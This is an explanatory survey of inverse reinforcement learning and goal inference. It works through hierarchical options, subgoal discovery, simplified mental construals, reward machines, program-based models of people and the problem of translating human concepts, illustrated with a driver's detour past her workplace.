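Suppose a woman loses 4 points in time and fuel when she drives directly to the supermarket. She loses 6 when she drives past her workplace, unless she likes the street on that route, in which case her enjoyment reduces the loss to 4. She takes the route past her workplace five times in a row.

A flat Boltzmann model with β = 1 treats every trip as a free choice between the two routes. If she doesn't care about the street, she takes the detour with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12. If she likes it, the routes are equally good and the probability is 0.5. Each detour is about 4.2 times as likely if she likes the street, so five detours favour that explanation by about 1,300 to 1.

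Now suppose there is an even chance that she knows only the detour, because she drives to work every day and has never looked for another way. In that case she takes it every time, whatever she thinks of the street. The probability of five detours becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.12⁵ = 0.500 if she doesn't care about the street, and

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ = 0.516 if she likes it.

The odds fall to about 1.03 to 1, so the five trips provide almost no evidence about her tastes. Even a small chance that she doesn't know the direct route greatly weakens the inference.

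| Initial chance that she knows only the detour | Odds that she likes the street after five detours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 31 to 1 |
| 1% | 4.1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.03 to 1 |

More detours don't help. If the initial chance is 1%, the odds reach 11 to 1 after three detours, then drop to 1.1 to 1 after ten. Someone who found the two routes equally good would have gone direct by then, so ignorance becomes the better explanation. A single direct trip after the first five detours would show that she knows the way and raise the odds to about 740 to 1. The drawback of this caution is that if she likes the street and happens to take the detour every time, the observer never finds out.

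### Choosing among skills

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of reasoning into Bayesian IRL. They assume that a person chooses among options, each with an initiation set of states where she can start it, a policy to follow, and a termination function that gives the probability that it ends in each state she reaches. An ordinary action counts as an option that ends after one step. The person picks option o in state s with probability

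P(o | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, o)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, o′)),

where the sum runs over all the options she has. This is the Boltzmann rule again, but Q(s, o) now means the total reward she can expect if she carries out o and then goes on choosing in the same error-prone way. The change explains why a familiar skill is attractive even when it isn't the best route. Ten separate choices give her ten chances to go wrong, whereas an option takes one choice, and Cundy and Filan assume that she carries it out more reliably than she plans.

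The observer sees her actions but not her options. If she walks north twice and then west, she may have made three separate choices, or she may have chosen "go to the corner" and then a step west. The likelihood adds up every possibility:

P(actions | R) = Σᵢ P(actions | sequence i) × Πₖ P(oᵢₖ | sᵢₖ, R).

Here i runs over all the sequences of options that could have produced the record, and k over the choices within a sequence. The first factor is the probability that the sequence produces exactly the observed actions. Suppose she picks a step north with probability 0.2 each time, "go to the corner" with probability 0.5, and the final step west with probability 0.4. The total is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.216, and 93% of it comes from the sequence that uses the skill.

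To find the sequences, Cundy and Filan's algorithm works through the record from the start. At each point it looks for every option that could account for the next stretch of actions, and adds that option to every sequence that has reached the point. A random search then moves among reward functions. It proposes a small change, solves the planning problem again, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new reward explains the behaviour. The share of time the search spends at each reward function approximates that function's probability. If the observer doesn't know the person's options either, the search also moves among sets of options, ω, so that

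P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Σ P(ω) P(actions | R, ω),

where the sum is over all the sets that the observer considers possible.

### A simulated taxi and a real game

Cundy and Filan first tried the method on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. The driver collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and takes them to a destination. Each move costs 1 point, a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger costs 10, and a delivery earns 20. Up to five squares are free to enter, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver enjoys them, and the observer has to work out which. There are 68,406 ways to choose those squares. (The paper's figure of about 6.7 million counts the same squares in a different order as a different choice.)

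The driver's skills are useful but slightly off target. For example, one takes the taxi to a square beside a landmark, as if the driver worked there and found it easiest to go to work first. An observer that modeled these skills kept assigning high probability to the true reward as the number of trips it observed rose to five. A flat observer, which did not model the skills, assigned the true reward less and less probability, because repeated detours are harder to explain as noise.

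In the harder test, the observer didn't know the driver's skills. It considered every set of up to three skills, where each skill was an efficient drive to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, and with the right value of β, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55. The flat model gave the true reward less than 0.03. This is a large improvement, but there were only 697 sets to consider, and the driver's real skills were of the kind included in those sets.

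The second test used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game records each player's target, so the right answer is known. The observer sees the first few pages of a game and has to pick the player's target from two candidates, the true one and a random page equally far from the player's current position, so guessing would succeed half the time.

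Cundy and Filan assumed that a player loses 1 point for each click and earns 20 for reaching the target. The options they gave every simulated player were skills for navigating to the pages that players visited most, such as "United States", "Europe" and "Earth". The best fit had about 150 options, with β = 0.4 for choosing among them and 3.0 for carrying them out. This suggests that a typical player knows how to reach one or two hundred topics and has trouble finding others. Adding the options raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. That is about as accurate as a method that compares the wording of the pages, but less accurate than the best results by Robert West and Jure Leskovec, who designed features of the pages by hand.

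The gain is modest, and it doesn't show that players plan with options. Popular pages have many links, and players may click towards them for that reason alone. The same doubt arose in Correa and colleagues' network experiment, where a similarly simple rule best predicted people's subgoals. Wikispeedia is also a less demanding test than the taxi task, because the observer only has to identify a target and already knows the rest of the reward function.

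### When the stop is part of the job

Cundy and Filan treat a skill as a planning shortcut. A person uses it because she can't work out the best route, so an observer should discount the detours it causes when inferring what she wants. Nakahashi and colleagues, whose warehouse experiment showed how people judge a worker's intentions, treat the hierarchy as part of the task. A worker leaves the shortest path to fetch an item because the item is on her list.

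In the model, a job has a destination and one or more lists of items, which act as subgoals. The worker loses 2 points per step and earns 100 for arriving with everything. While she heads for one item, the model uses the Boltzmann rule for that item alone to calculate the probability of each step, then multiplies these probabilities over the whole path. A path that misses an item on the list has probability zero.

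The observer doesn't know how many lists there are. Nakahashi and colleagues used a prior under which a new path probably shares a list with earlier ones, and is more likely to join a list that already has more paths. With the experiment's settings, the eighth path had only about a 0.2% prior chance of needing its own list. The algorithm alternates between reassigning paths to lists and redrawing each list to fit its paths. Without the assumption that paths share lists, the correlation with participants' answers fell from 0.973 to 0.644.

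Nakahashi and colleagues also tested whether the inferred subgoals were useful. A simulated helper used data from earlier deliveries and the start of a new one to choose which item to fetch for the worker. With data from only a few deliveries, it helped almost as much as a helper given the lists in advance. The researchers call their scenarios extremely simplistic and note that real workers would favour efficient lists over inefficient ones, a preference the model does not account for.

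The two approaches draw opposite conclusions from the same detour. A driver might always go past her workplace because she knows no other route or because she has to collect a parcel there. These explanations call for different help, but both give the detour a probability of 1 on every trip, so seeing more detours never changes the observer's initial odds between them.

| Why she drives past her workplace | What an assistant should do if a direct route is available |
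|---|---|
| It is the only route she knows | Take the direct route |
| She has to collect a parcel there | Keep the stop |
| She likes the street, which makes the costs equal | Either route will do |

A more detailed record might settle the question, for instance by showing that she parks and goes inside. Without such details, interpreting her behavior as a shortcut or as something she wants requires a normative assumption, which most methods for finding subgoals make implicitly.

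### Cutting a record into subgoals

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain a long demonstration with several simple reward functions instead of one complicated one. Each function gives a fixed reward at one state, the subgoal, and none elsewhere. The input is a set of states with the action taken in each. Michini and How assume that the demonstrator reached all her subgoals, so the algorithm first works out the best way to reach every state she visited. It then repeatedly picks a new subgoal for each group of actions, favouring states the actions seem to lead towards, and moves each action, with some randomness, to the group whose subgoal explains it best. A prior keeps the number of groups small.

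In a 20-by-20 gridworld, Michini and How's algorithm found the three subgoals that a simulated demonstrator visited in turn. It also found all four subgoals of a second demonstrator, who finished where she had started. Three methods that infer a single reward function, including those of Abbeel and Ng and of Ramachandran and Amir, failed on this loop, because no single reward on the agent's position explains why she leaves a place and later comes back to it. When a single reward function had produced the behaviour, Michini and How's algorithm did about as well as those three methods.

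*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that the method treats each action separately and ignores the order of events. The method also can't distinguish what someone does out of habit from what they do for a purpose. Applied to the woman's drives, it would probably identify her workplace as a subgoal, which is a fair description of what she does. But Michini and How suggest that a machine could use the subgoals as waypoints and visit them in the demonstrated order. A machine that did this would keep repeating her habit of driving past her workplace.

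Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, wanted subgoals for a different reason. In their problems the true reward is already known but comes too late to learn from, such as a single point for a successfully parked car. Their method has three steps:

1. It finds the moments in each demonstration when the pattern of movement changes, and keeps those that recur at similar places and times across demonstrations.
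2. It adds a checklist to the state, recording which of these subgoals the car has already reached.
3. It runs maximum entropy IRL on the enlarged state, so that the inferred reward can depend on progress through the task.

The checklist solves the loop problem, because the same place now counts as two different states before and after a subgoal. From five demonstrations of parallel parking, the method found two intermediate positions. After 1,250 practice attempts, a car trained with the resulting reward parked successfully 93% of the time, against 60% for the baseline without subgoals. When the car couldn't sense its own speed, it succeeded 86% of the time after 2,000 attempts, against under 10% for the baseline.

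These results show that subgoals make a task easier to learn, but they don't show that the demonstrator wanted them. Subgoals can also hinder learning. Krishnan and colleagues found that adding them made learning 60% slower in a maze with only one path to the exit.

Another possibility is to ask a person for the subgoals. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with one or two full demonstrations and a person's list of places that any successful route must pass through. The machine tries each leg of the route. If it takes too many steps, it receives a demonstration of that leg only, and it learns from its own failures as well as from the demonstrations. In three gridworlds and a parking task with about 5,000 states, this generally took less demonstration than showing the whole task again after every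 failure. Randomly chosen subgoals worked in the smallest gridworld but not in the next size up, so the person's choice mattered. (A shortest-path program produced the demonstrations, and people supplied only the subgoals.)

Their definition of a subgoal, a state that lies on every route to the goal, would exclude the woman's workplace, because she could drive directly to the supermarket. Excluding it is right if the detour is a habit, but wrong if she has a parcel to collect there. The definition covers only the places she must pass through given the map, and it can be applied only once someone has specified the goal.

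### Why inferring the skills doesn't scale

When the list of options is known, the main difficulty is the number of ways to divide up a record. If any stretch of a 20-step route could have been a single option, the route can be divided in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways. Cundy and Filan listed every sequence of options that fits the record, and left out Wikispeedia games of more than 20 steps because the computation became too difficult. In principle, an observer could avoid listing the sequences by keeping a running total of the probability of reaching each point in the record, because each choice depends only on the current state.

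Unknown options are a much bigger problem. If an option always takes the same action in a given state, it can have any of |A|^|S| policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the taxi, with 6 actions and 500 states, that is 6⁵⁰⁰, or about 10³⁸⁹. Any combination of these policies could be the set of options, so the number of possible sets is 2 raised to that power. Cundy and Filan cut this number to 697 by deciding in advance what a taxi driver's skills would look like. They say that their search could not handle inferring the 150 options of a Wikispeedia player. The search also has to solve the planning problem again for each new set it tries.

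Methods that look for subgoals can also require heavy computation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes this problem in Michini and How's approach when there are many states or the demonstrations are long. Restricting subgoals to states the demonstrator visited reduces the computation, but it rules out any goal she had not yet reached when the demonstration ended.

Flexible options can explain any behaviour, and faster computers would not remove this difficulty. If the observer allows for a driver whose only skill is to do exactly what she did, every reward function fits her behaviour perfectly. This is another form of the indifferent planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. Cundy and Filan's model is less extreme, because the person can always choose single steps instead, so her reward still affects whether she uses a skill. But her reward affects fewer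 choices. If she carried out 20 steps as one skill, the observer has one piece of evidence about what she wants, rather than the 20 that separate decisions would have given.

A limit on the number of skills reduces this freedom. Many current methods for discovering skills do something similar, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning. They give every step of a recording a hidden skill label and a marker for whether a new skill begins there, then train a network to choose labels that make the recorded actions probable. Some also favor short descriptions of the data. A short description captures whatever a person repeats, whether she regularly drives past her workplace out of habit or to collect a parcel.

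### What newer methods infer

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly simplified the problem by supplying part of the hierarchy or by not inferring the reward. Crowley and colleagues, for example, defined the capture-the-flag options in advance. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, a 2025 paper, takes the list of possible subtasks as given and infers which one each team member is pursuing, sometimes using a few labelled examples. It learns a model of how the team behaves rather than a reward.

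*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) needs no such list. It finds a hierarchy of skills from observations alone, without recorded actions. It then uses the actions to turn the skills into usable options, by training a policy for each skill and learning when the skill can start and end. A separate program learns to choose among the options by reinforcement learning. A library like this could give an observer a short list of plausible skills instead of 10³⁸⁹, but the observer still wouldn't know why the person used them.

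Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) give the most complete treatment of uncertainty in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*. They assume that the observer has a full set of recipes for breaking tasks into smaller tasks, such as "make soup" into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. In their model, a person chooses among recipes by a Boltzmann rule that favours those that take less effort, and carries out the steps in any order the recipe allows. Adding up the probabilities of all possible plans is too slow, so for each goal they compare only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan overall.

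Suppose a cook has picked up some cream. The shortest plan for soup takes 4 steps without cream and 6 with it, while the shortest plan for dessert takes 7 steps and needs cream. A system that looks for the shortest plan containing cream will infer soup. Comparing each dish's shortest plan with cream to its shortest plan overall favours dessert, because cream adds 2 steps to making soup and none to making dessert. In the simplest version of this method, dessert is e², or about 7, times as likely as soup.

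Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooks with more than 1,000 possible meals. An existing planner shortlisted up to five goals, and the method ranked them.

| Share of the cooking observed | True goal ranked first | True goal on the shortlist | Earlier method's single guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 22.3% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 72.9% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 99.8% | 80.9% |
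| 80% | 80.3% | 100.0% | 91.5% |

The new method did better than the earlier one at first and worse later. A simpler version that considered only plan length matched the earlier method almost exactly throughout, so both the gain and the loss came from the fuller model, which covers the choice of recipes, the order of the steps and the cook's progress. The framework can in theory also handle actions that no recipe contains, such as a cook picking up a plate for no reason, but this requires a kind of planner that is hardly available. A habit outside the recipes can therefore still make the true goal look impossible.

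Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, infer more of the structure and use real demonstrations. A person guides a robot arm through a delicate job, such as gripping and locking a box, up to three times. The method then infers how many skills the job involves, where each one ends, and what limits apply during it, including limits on force. An earlier method had to repeat its planning calculations whenever a limit changed. Varying each limit independently would have made the number of repeats grow exponentially, so that method treated the limits as all in force or all absent. Willibald and Lee infer the limits separately from the planning, so the amount of planning doesn't depend on how many features they consider.

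The method judges whether a movement was aimed at a possible subgoal by dividing the value of the demonstrated path to it by the value of the best path. With a discount factor of 0.9, a six-step route to a place four steps away scores 0.9² = 0.81, while a direct route scores 1. If the woman's drives were demonstrations, the supermarket would score 0.81 as the aim of the whole trip, and her workplace would score 1 as the aim of the first part, which favors making it a subgoal. Assuming that someone meant to reach a place because they took an efficient path to it is usually harmless when teaching a robot, since a person who guides the arm through a particular position generally wants it to go there, but the assumption is much riskier for someone going about her day.

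Other systems learn several levels without establishing what the levels mean. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, to predict where simulated people were walking on a campus map with 3,185 locations. After a quarter of the route, its Brier score was 0.10, compared with 0.86 for the next best method (0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible). Three layers also predicted better than two or one. But the simulated walkers always took the shortest path, so they had no subgoals or habits for the layers to represent. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ties the layers to actual mental states.

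In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026), the levels do have fixed meanings, because the researchers defined them as actions, activities, low-level intentions and high-level intentions. From the start of an episode, the system predicts the rest at all four levels. It predicted actions better than the strongest competing system, by 1.7 percentage points one step ahead and 7.3 points three steps ahead. The rules connecting the levels held in 96.8% of its predicted episodes but only 73.9% of the real ones. Agreement with a hierarchy is therefore poor evidence that the hierarchy is right.

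*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to combining the two kinds of hierarchy. It represents the demonstrator's intention as a short computer program that can specify subgoals, their order, and constraints such as how far apart two objects should be. It scores each program by how probable the demonstration would be if a planner with limited abilities were trying to carry it out, allowing for errors in both the choice of steps and the movements. The method can therefore include a stop in the program when it belongs to the task and attribute a clumsy route to the planner's limitations.

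## Can a goal be inferred in the demonstrator's own concepts?

A method that infers skills and subgoals can allow for a person who plans badly, but it usually assumes that she pictures her surroundings as the observer does. People plan with a much simpler picture than that. Someone crossing town thinks about a few streets and may not know she could cut through the library. If an observer with a complete map sees her walk around the library, it may conclude that she enjoys the longer walk.

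### Choosing what to think about

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people adjust this picture to suit the plan they are making. They call the simplified picture a construal. In their model it is a set c of the causes and effects that the person bothers to consider, such as "if I walk into the sofa, I stop". Each one is a function φᵢ that scores the possible results of an action, and multiplying the functions together gives the world she plans in:

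P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π φᵢ(s′ | s, a), for every i in c.

She finds the best plan π_c for this simplified world, then carries it out in the real one. The value of the construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is what the plan really earns and |c| is the number of causes and effects she considered. Suppose she wants to drag a coffee table across the living room. If she forgets the sofa behind her, she will trip over it and lose 5 points, so thinking about it is worth 1 point of effort. A lamp in the far corner also costs 1 point to think about but makes no difference to the plan, so she should leave it out.

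Ho and colleagues tested the model with mazes. In one experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that were worth considering according to the model. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction was associated with a 0.133 increase in awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

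People may misjudge their own awareness, so another 78 participants said which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. Some obstacles in these mazes lay far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. The model predicted both how accurate and how confident people were. It still did so after the researchers controlled for the memories of two groups who did not have to plan. One group of 88 only looked at the patterns, and the other group of 80 followed a trail along another participant's route. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten rival explanations, including an obstacle's distance from the route. The model was one of the two best single predictors on all nine measures.

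This is good evidence that people notice what matters to their plans, although it leaves open how they find a good construal. The participants all had a known goal, and the model needs that goal to predict what they will notice. Someone with a lot to gain from a shortcut, for example, has more reason to look for one. An observer who doesn't know the demonstrator's goal therefore has to infer both what she wants and what she notices at the same time.

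### When ignorance looks like a preference

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, brought construals into inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who stands in a bicycle lane may not know what the markings mean, but an observer who assumes she does might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Rane and colleagues argue that a machine has to share a person's concepts, or at least represent them, before it can learn what she values.

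Standard Bayesian IRL assumes that she plans with the real transition function T. Rane and colleagues infer the transition function she has in mind, T̃, along with her reward function:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Here ζ is her observed behaviour, and its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of her actions, calculated as if T̃ were true. Evans and colleagues had already inferred single beliefs, such as whether a diner knew that a shop had closed, but a construal can leave out a whole kind of thing, such as bicycle lanes.

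To measure how much harm the standard assumption can do, Rane and colleagues borrow a bound that Luca Viano and colleagues proved in 2021. A learner that ignores the construal and one that models it end up with policies whose values differ by at most

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where |R|max is the largest reward in size and the last term is the largest total difference between the real and imagined probabilities for any action. The bound grows quickly with γ, but it is only a ceiling, and for serious misunderstandings it is too high to be informative. If she thinks an open door is locked, the last term is 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, although no two policies can differ by more than 20.

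The better evidence comes from a simulation by Rane and colleagues. In their example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. They simulated this situation in three mazes. In one, she could reach her favourite without going through a building, and she did. In the other two, she saw no way in and chose the alternative. From these choices, standard IRL confidently inferred that she preferred the alternative, while the joint method inferred her real preference.

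A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and the observer starts with no idea which one she prefers.

| Initial chance that she doesn't know the buildings are open | Odds after the three trips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 for the restaurant |
| 1% | 4.5 to 1 for the restaurant |
| 8% | About even |
| 20% | 2.2 to 1 for the bakery |
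| 50% | 5 to 1 for the bakery |

The result depends on the one trip when she could reach both places by the street. If the observer had seen only the other two trips, no assumption about what she knew would have favoured the bakery. Her path can also help, because someone who walks all the way round an unlocked building probably doesn't know she could go through it.

Rane and colleagues also showed the paths of four simulated people to 100 participants, who judged which goal each person preferred and whether that person knew about the openings. In the hard case, 70% identified the right preference, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three. The joint method's inferences about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the participants', compared with 0.757 for standard IRL, though these figures are very imprecise with only four cases.

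The instructions told participants that people might overlook the openings and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are given it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The joint method was also given this explanation. Rane and colleagues accept that a list of possible misunderstandings written in advance would be "clearly insufficient" outside the laboratory. For example, someone may not apply for financial support because she doesn't know she is eligible, and an observer has to think of that possibility before giving it a probability.

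### Four ways to write down an abstract goal

A construal leaves things out of the observer's description but keeps the rest in the observer's terms. Abstract goals need terms of their own. Suppose a woman collects a coffee and takes it to her office without crossing the main road. Researchers could write this down in several ways.

| Form | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Formula in temporal logic | At some point coffee, and after that the office; at no point the main road |
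| Reward machine | One stage until she has the coffee, another until she reaches the office, and a failure stage for crossing the main road |
| Program | If she has no coffee, walk to the café; otherwise walk to the office; avoid the main road |
| Sentence | "She wants to take a coffee to work without crossing the main road" |

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing the order of events. A learner usually receives demonstrations, often labelled as successes or failures, and looks for a formula that the successes satisfy and the failures violate. Many formulas fit, including some that are almost uninformative, so researchers restrict the search to a few templates. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) add in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* that the approach may need many labelled examples.

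Shehab and colleagues instead infer reward machines, which track a task's progress. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a reward machine as a set of stages, a list of events it can detect, a rule for how events move the task between stages, and a reward for each move. It resembles the checklist of subgoals that Krishnan and colleagues added to the state, but it can also branch, loop and fail.

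The inference starts from a simple observation. If the woman turns left at a corner after one sequence of events and right after another, the two sequences must have put her in different stages. Each such pair is a constraint, and a program that solves logical puzzles looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all of them. Ordinary IRL then finds the rewards. The learner needs a map, a label for every place, a limit on the number of stages, and the probability of each of her actions after every sequence of labels up to a certain length. Shehab and colleagues proved that a length of

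(number of states) × (maximum number of stages)²

is always enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour in that environment. For a patrol of four rooms on a 16-square grid, with at most four stages, that is 256 steps. In practice, sequences of six were enough.

One of their tests shows where the method fails. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, while avoiding a third that would ruin the job. After either success or failure, the robot had nothing left to gain, so it moved at random in both cases. The learner found more than 1,000 machines with up to four stages that fitted its behaviour. The smallest had only three stages and used the same one for both the finished job and the ruined one.

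The researchers supplied the labels in these tests, so the learner already had the right concepts. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner must also infer the concepts. It is given only the squares the demonstrator visits and how she acts after each sequence of squares. It then searches for a reward machine and a grouping of the squares that together explain her behaviour. On a 16-square warehouse grid, it correctly separated the pick-up point, the drop-off point, a danger zone and everywhere else. On the patrol grid, it recovered all four rooms. Only the names of the groups and stages remained undetermined.

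The computation was heavy even for such small grids. Sequences of up to nine steps on the patrol grid gave 414 million pairs of histories that had to end in different stages. These pairs took up about 25 gigabytes, and the whole calculation took two hours. A more selective version needed 0.15 gigabytes and about an hour. It looks for pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, then checks how the demonstrator acts after those histories. This requires seeing how she behaves in situations the learner chooses, which a passive observer can't do.

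Of these methods, this one comes closest to inferring the demonstrator's own concepts, because its groups come from distinctions she makes in her behaviour. But each group is just a list of squares. The learner can detect that she treats four squares alike, but not that they are all part of a kitchen, so it can't find the kitchen in another building. The theory also assumes that she follows the causal-entropy model exactly and that the learner has access to her action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and leave noisy data and larger environments for later.

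### Programs and descriptions in words

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describe a person's routine as a short computer program. The input is a record of what she saw and did. A language model writes many Python programs that could have produced the record, and the method weights each program λ by

P(λ | record) ∝ P(λ) × Π P(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ),

where oᵢ is what she saw at step i and aᵢ is what she did. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program that gets one step wrong becomes 45 times less likely relative to one that gets it right.

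Jha and colleagues had ten people act out routines in a grid of walls and coloured blocks, while 25 others watched recordings and predicted the next moves. The programs predicted people's next moves about as well as the human observers, and better than imitation learning and two other methods that use language models. When Jha and colleagues moved scripted agents to a new layout, the programs were less accurate than in the original layout but still more accurate than the other methods. Human observers were much better than the programs at predicting moves in some purposeful tasks, such as taking every pink block to a corner.

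This method predicts what she will do. A program such as "drive past the workplace, then go to the supermarket" could describe either a habit or an errand, and running it would repeat any mistake it contains. Jha and colleagues note that their work covers only actions, not beliefs or goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, by contrast, separates the program for what she intends from the planner that carries it out, which allows for mistakes but requires a good model of the planner.

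Language can supply concepts for situations that nobody has modelled in advance. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, present a system called LIRAS. Its input is a written description of a situation, a series of pictures and a question, such as which gem a player is trying to reach. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the description into a formal model of the objects, the possible actions and their effects.
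2. The language model writes a model of the person, with her possible goals, beliefs and costs.
3. A version of the model that can read images works through the pictures square by square to recover what she did.
4. Bayesian inverse planning, which assumes Boltzmann rationality, gives a probability for each goal or belief.

Ying and colleagues compared the answers with the average judgements of human participants. The table gives the correlations for some of their tests. The last column is for a version in which the language model writes the same formal models but answers the question directly, without the Bayesian step.

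| What people judged | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS without Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's beliefs about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| The student's food preferences | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| How much an astronaut valued each package | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| How hard the astronaut found each terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| A player's target gem, when keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
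| A player's target gem, when keys fit doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |

The Bayesian step matters, because the language model, given the same formal description, did far worse without it. The comparison with o3 matters less now that much stronger models have replaced o3.

In one puzzle, a player walks away from the nearest keys, and the description affects which gem people think the player wants. If each key opens only one door, people conclude that it is gem B. If keys are reusable, they consider gem A about as likely as gem B, because one key further along would open both doors in the way. LIRAS made the same shift, while the other models still rated gem B more likely.

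LIRAS can also infer a false belief, such as a student's wrong guess about which truck is parked out of sight, because the description covers what the student can see. But its concepts come from the person who wrote the description, who may divide up the world differently from the person acting in it. LIRAS also needs the possible actions and rules spelled out, and it works only in worlds with discrete states. As in the experiments of Evans and colleagues, agreement with human judges shows that the inferences are human-like, not that they are correct.

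### Inferring one value from another

Many values never show up in behaviour because the person has no occasion to act on them, as with de Font-Reaulx's dislike of scorpions. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting them the value generalization problem. Statistics can predict some of these values, as when a music service uses the tastes of similar listeners to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. But there are no similar cases to use for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. The problem also grows with the machine's power, because a system that can affect almost anything has to predict what people think about almost anything, not just which songs they like.

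De Font-Reaulx's answer is that values have a rational structure, so an observer can work out what someone would think of a new outcome from what she already values and believes. In de Font-Reaulx's formula for the value of an outcome o, the impact on another outcome x is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

where P stands for her own beliefs. (This is a shorter form of de Font-Reaulx's expression.) The probabilities have to describe what o would cause. If people at high risk of flu are more likely to get vaccinated, flu might be more common among the vaccinated even though the vaccine works.

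An observer can also infer goals from actions. Someone who sees Miriam get a flu vaccination can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, then that she wants to avoid flu, and then that she would welcome other ways of avoiding it.

For this to work, the observer needs to know which outcomes Miriam values for their own sake, and still has to infer those values from behaviour or assume them. The observer also has to avoid counting a benefit twice. Miriam rates flu at −100, and vaccination cut her risk of flu by 6 percentage points, so the vaccination was worth 6 points. If 40 of those 100 points are for missing work, counting missed work separately would wrongly raise the value to 8.4.

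The observer must also know how much the new outcome matters to her for its own sake, and can't infer this from her other values. The inference about scorpions is safe because very few people are fond of them, but new things are often harder to judge. Two people with the same views on health, cost and animal welfare may still disagree about eating lab-grown meat because one of them finds the idea repulsive.

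Finally, the observer needs to know what the demonstrator believes, and those beliefs may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx mentions someone who values smoking only because he thinks it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. The formula can calculate what he values given his beliefs, or what he would value given better ones, but it doesn't determine which of these the AI should act on.

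### When the machine knows more than the person

Correcting a belief about smoking is fairly simple, because the smoker and the machine mean the same thing by "smoking" and "health". The problem is harder when better knowledge changes the concepts themselves. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer and can't observe directly, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, someone wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth asks what, if anything, the latent variables in her picture of the world correspond to outside it.

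A demonstrator's choices can't fully reveal her goal in her own concepts, even if she is perfectly rational, because they depend on her estimates of the variables she cares about and not on their true values. Her choices also reveal nothing about her concern for people whose lives she can't affect.

Suppose a woman in 1800, before anyone knew that germs cause disease, wants clean water. All the clear wells she has used were safe and all the cloudy ones made her ill, so her choices fit two meanings of "clean".

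| Water | Clean, if she wants clear water? | Clean, if she wants water that won't make her ill? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no harmful germs | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudy, harmful germs | No | No |
| Clear, harmful germs | Yes | No |
| Cloudy, no harmful germs | No | Yes |

A machine that can detect germs now has to choose between a clear, infected well and a cloudy, safe one. If it plans with her picture of the world, it can search for plans better than she can, but it can't use what it knows about germs, and it sends her to the infected well. If it plans with its own picture, it needs a way to translate. One approach is to give a probability φ(h | w) that a state w in the machine's picture counts as a state h in hers, and to calculate

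U(w) = Σ φ(h | w) U_H(h),

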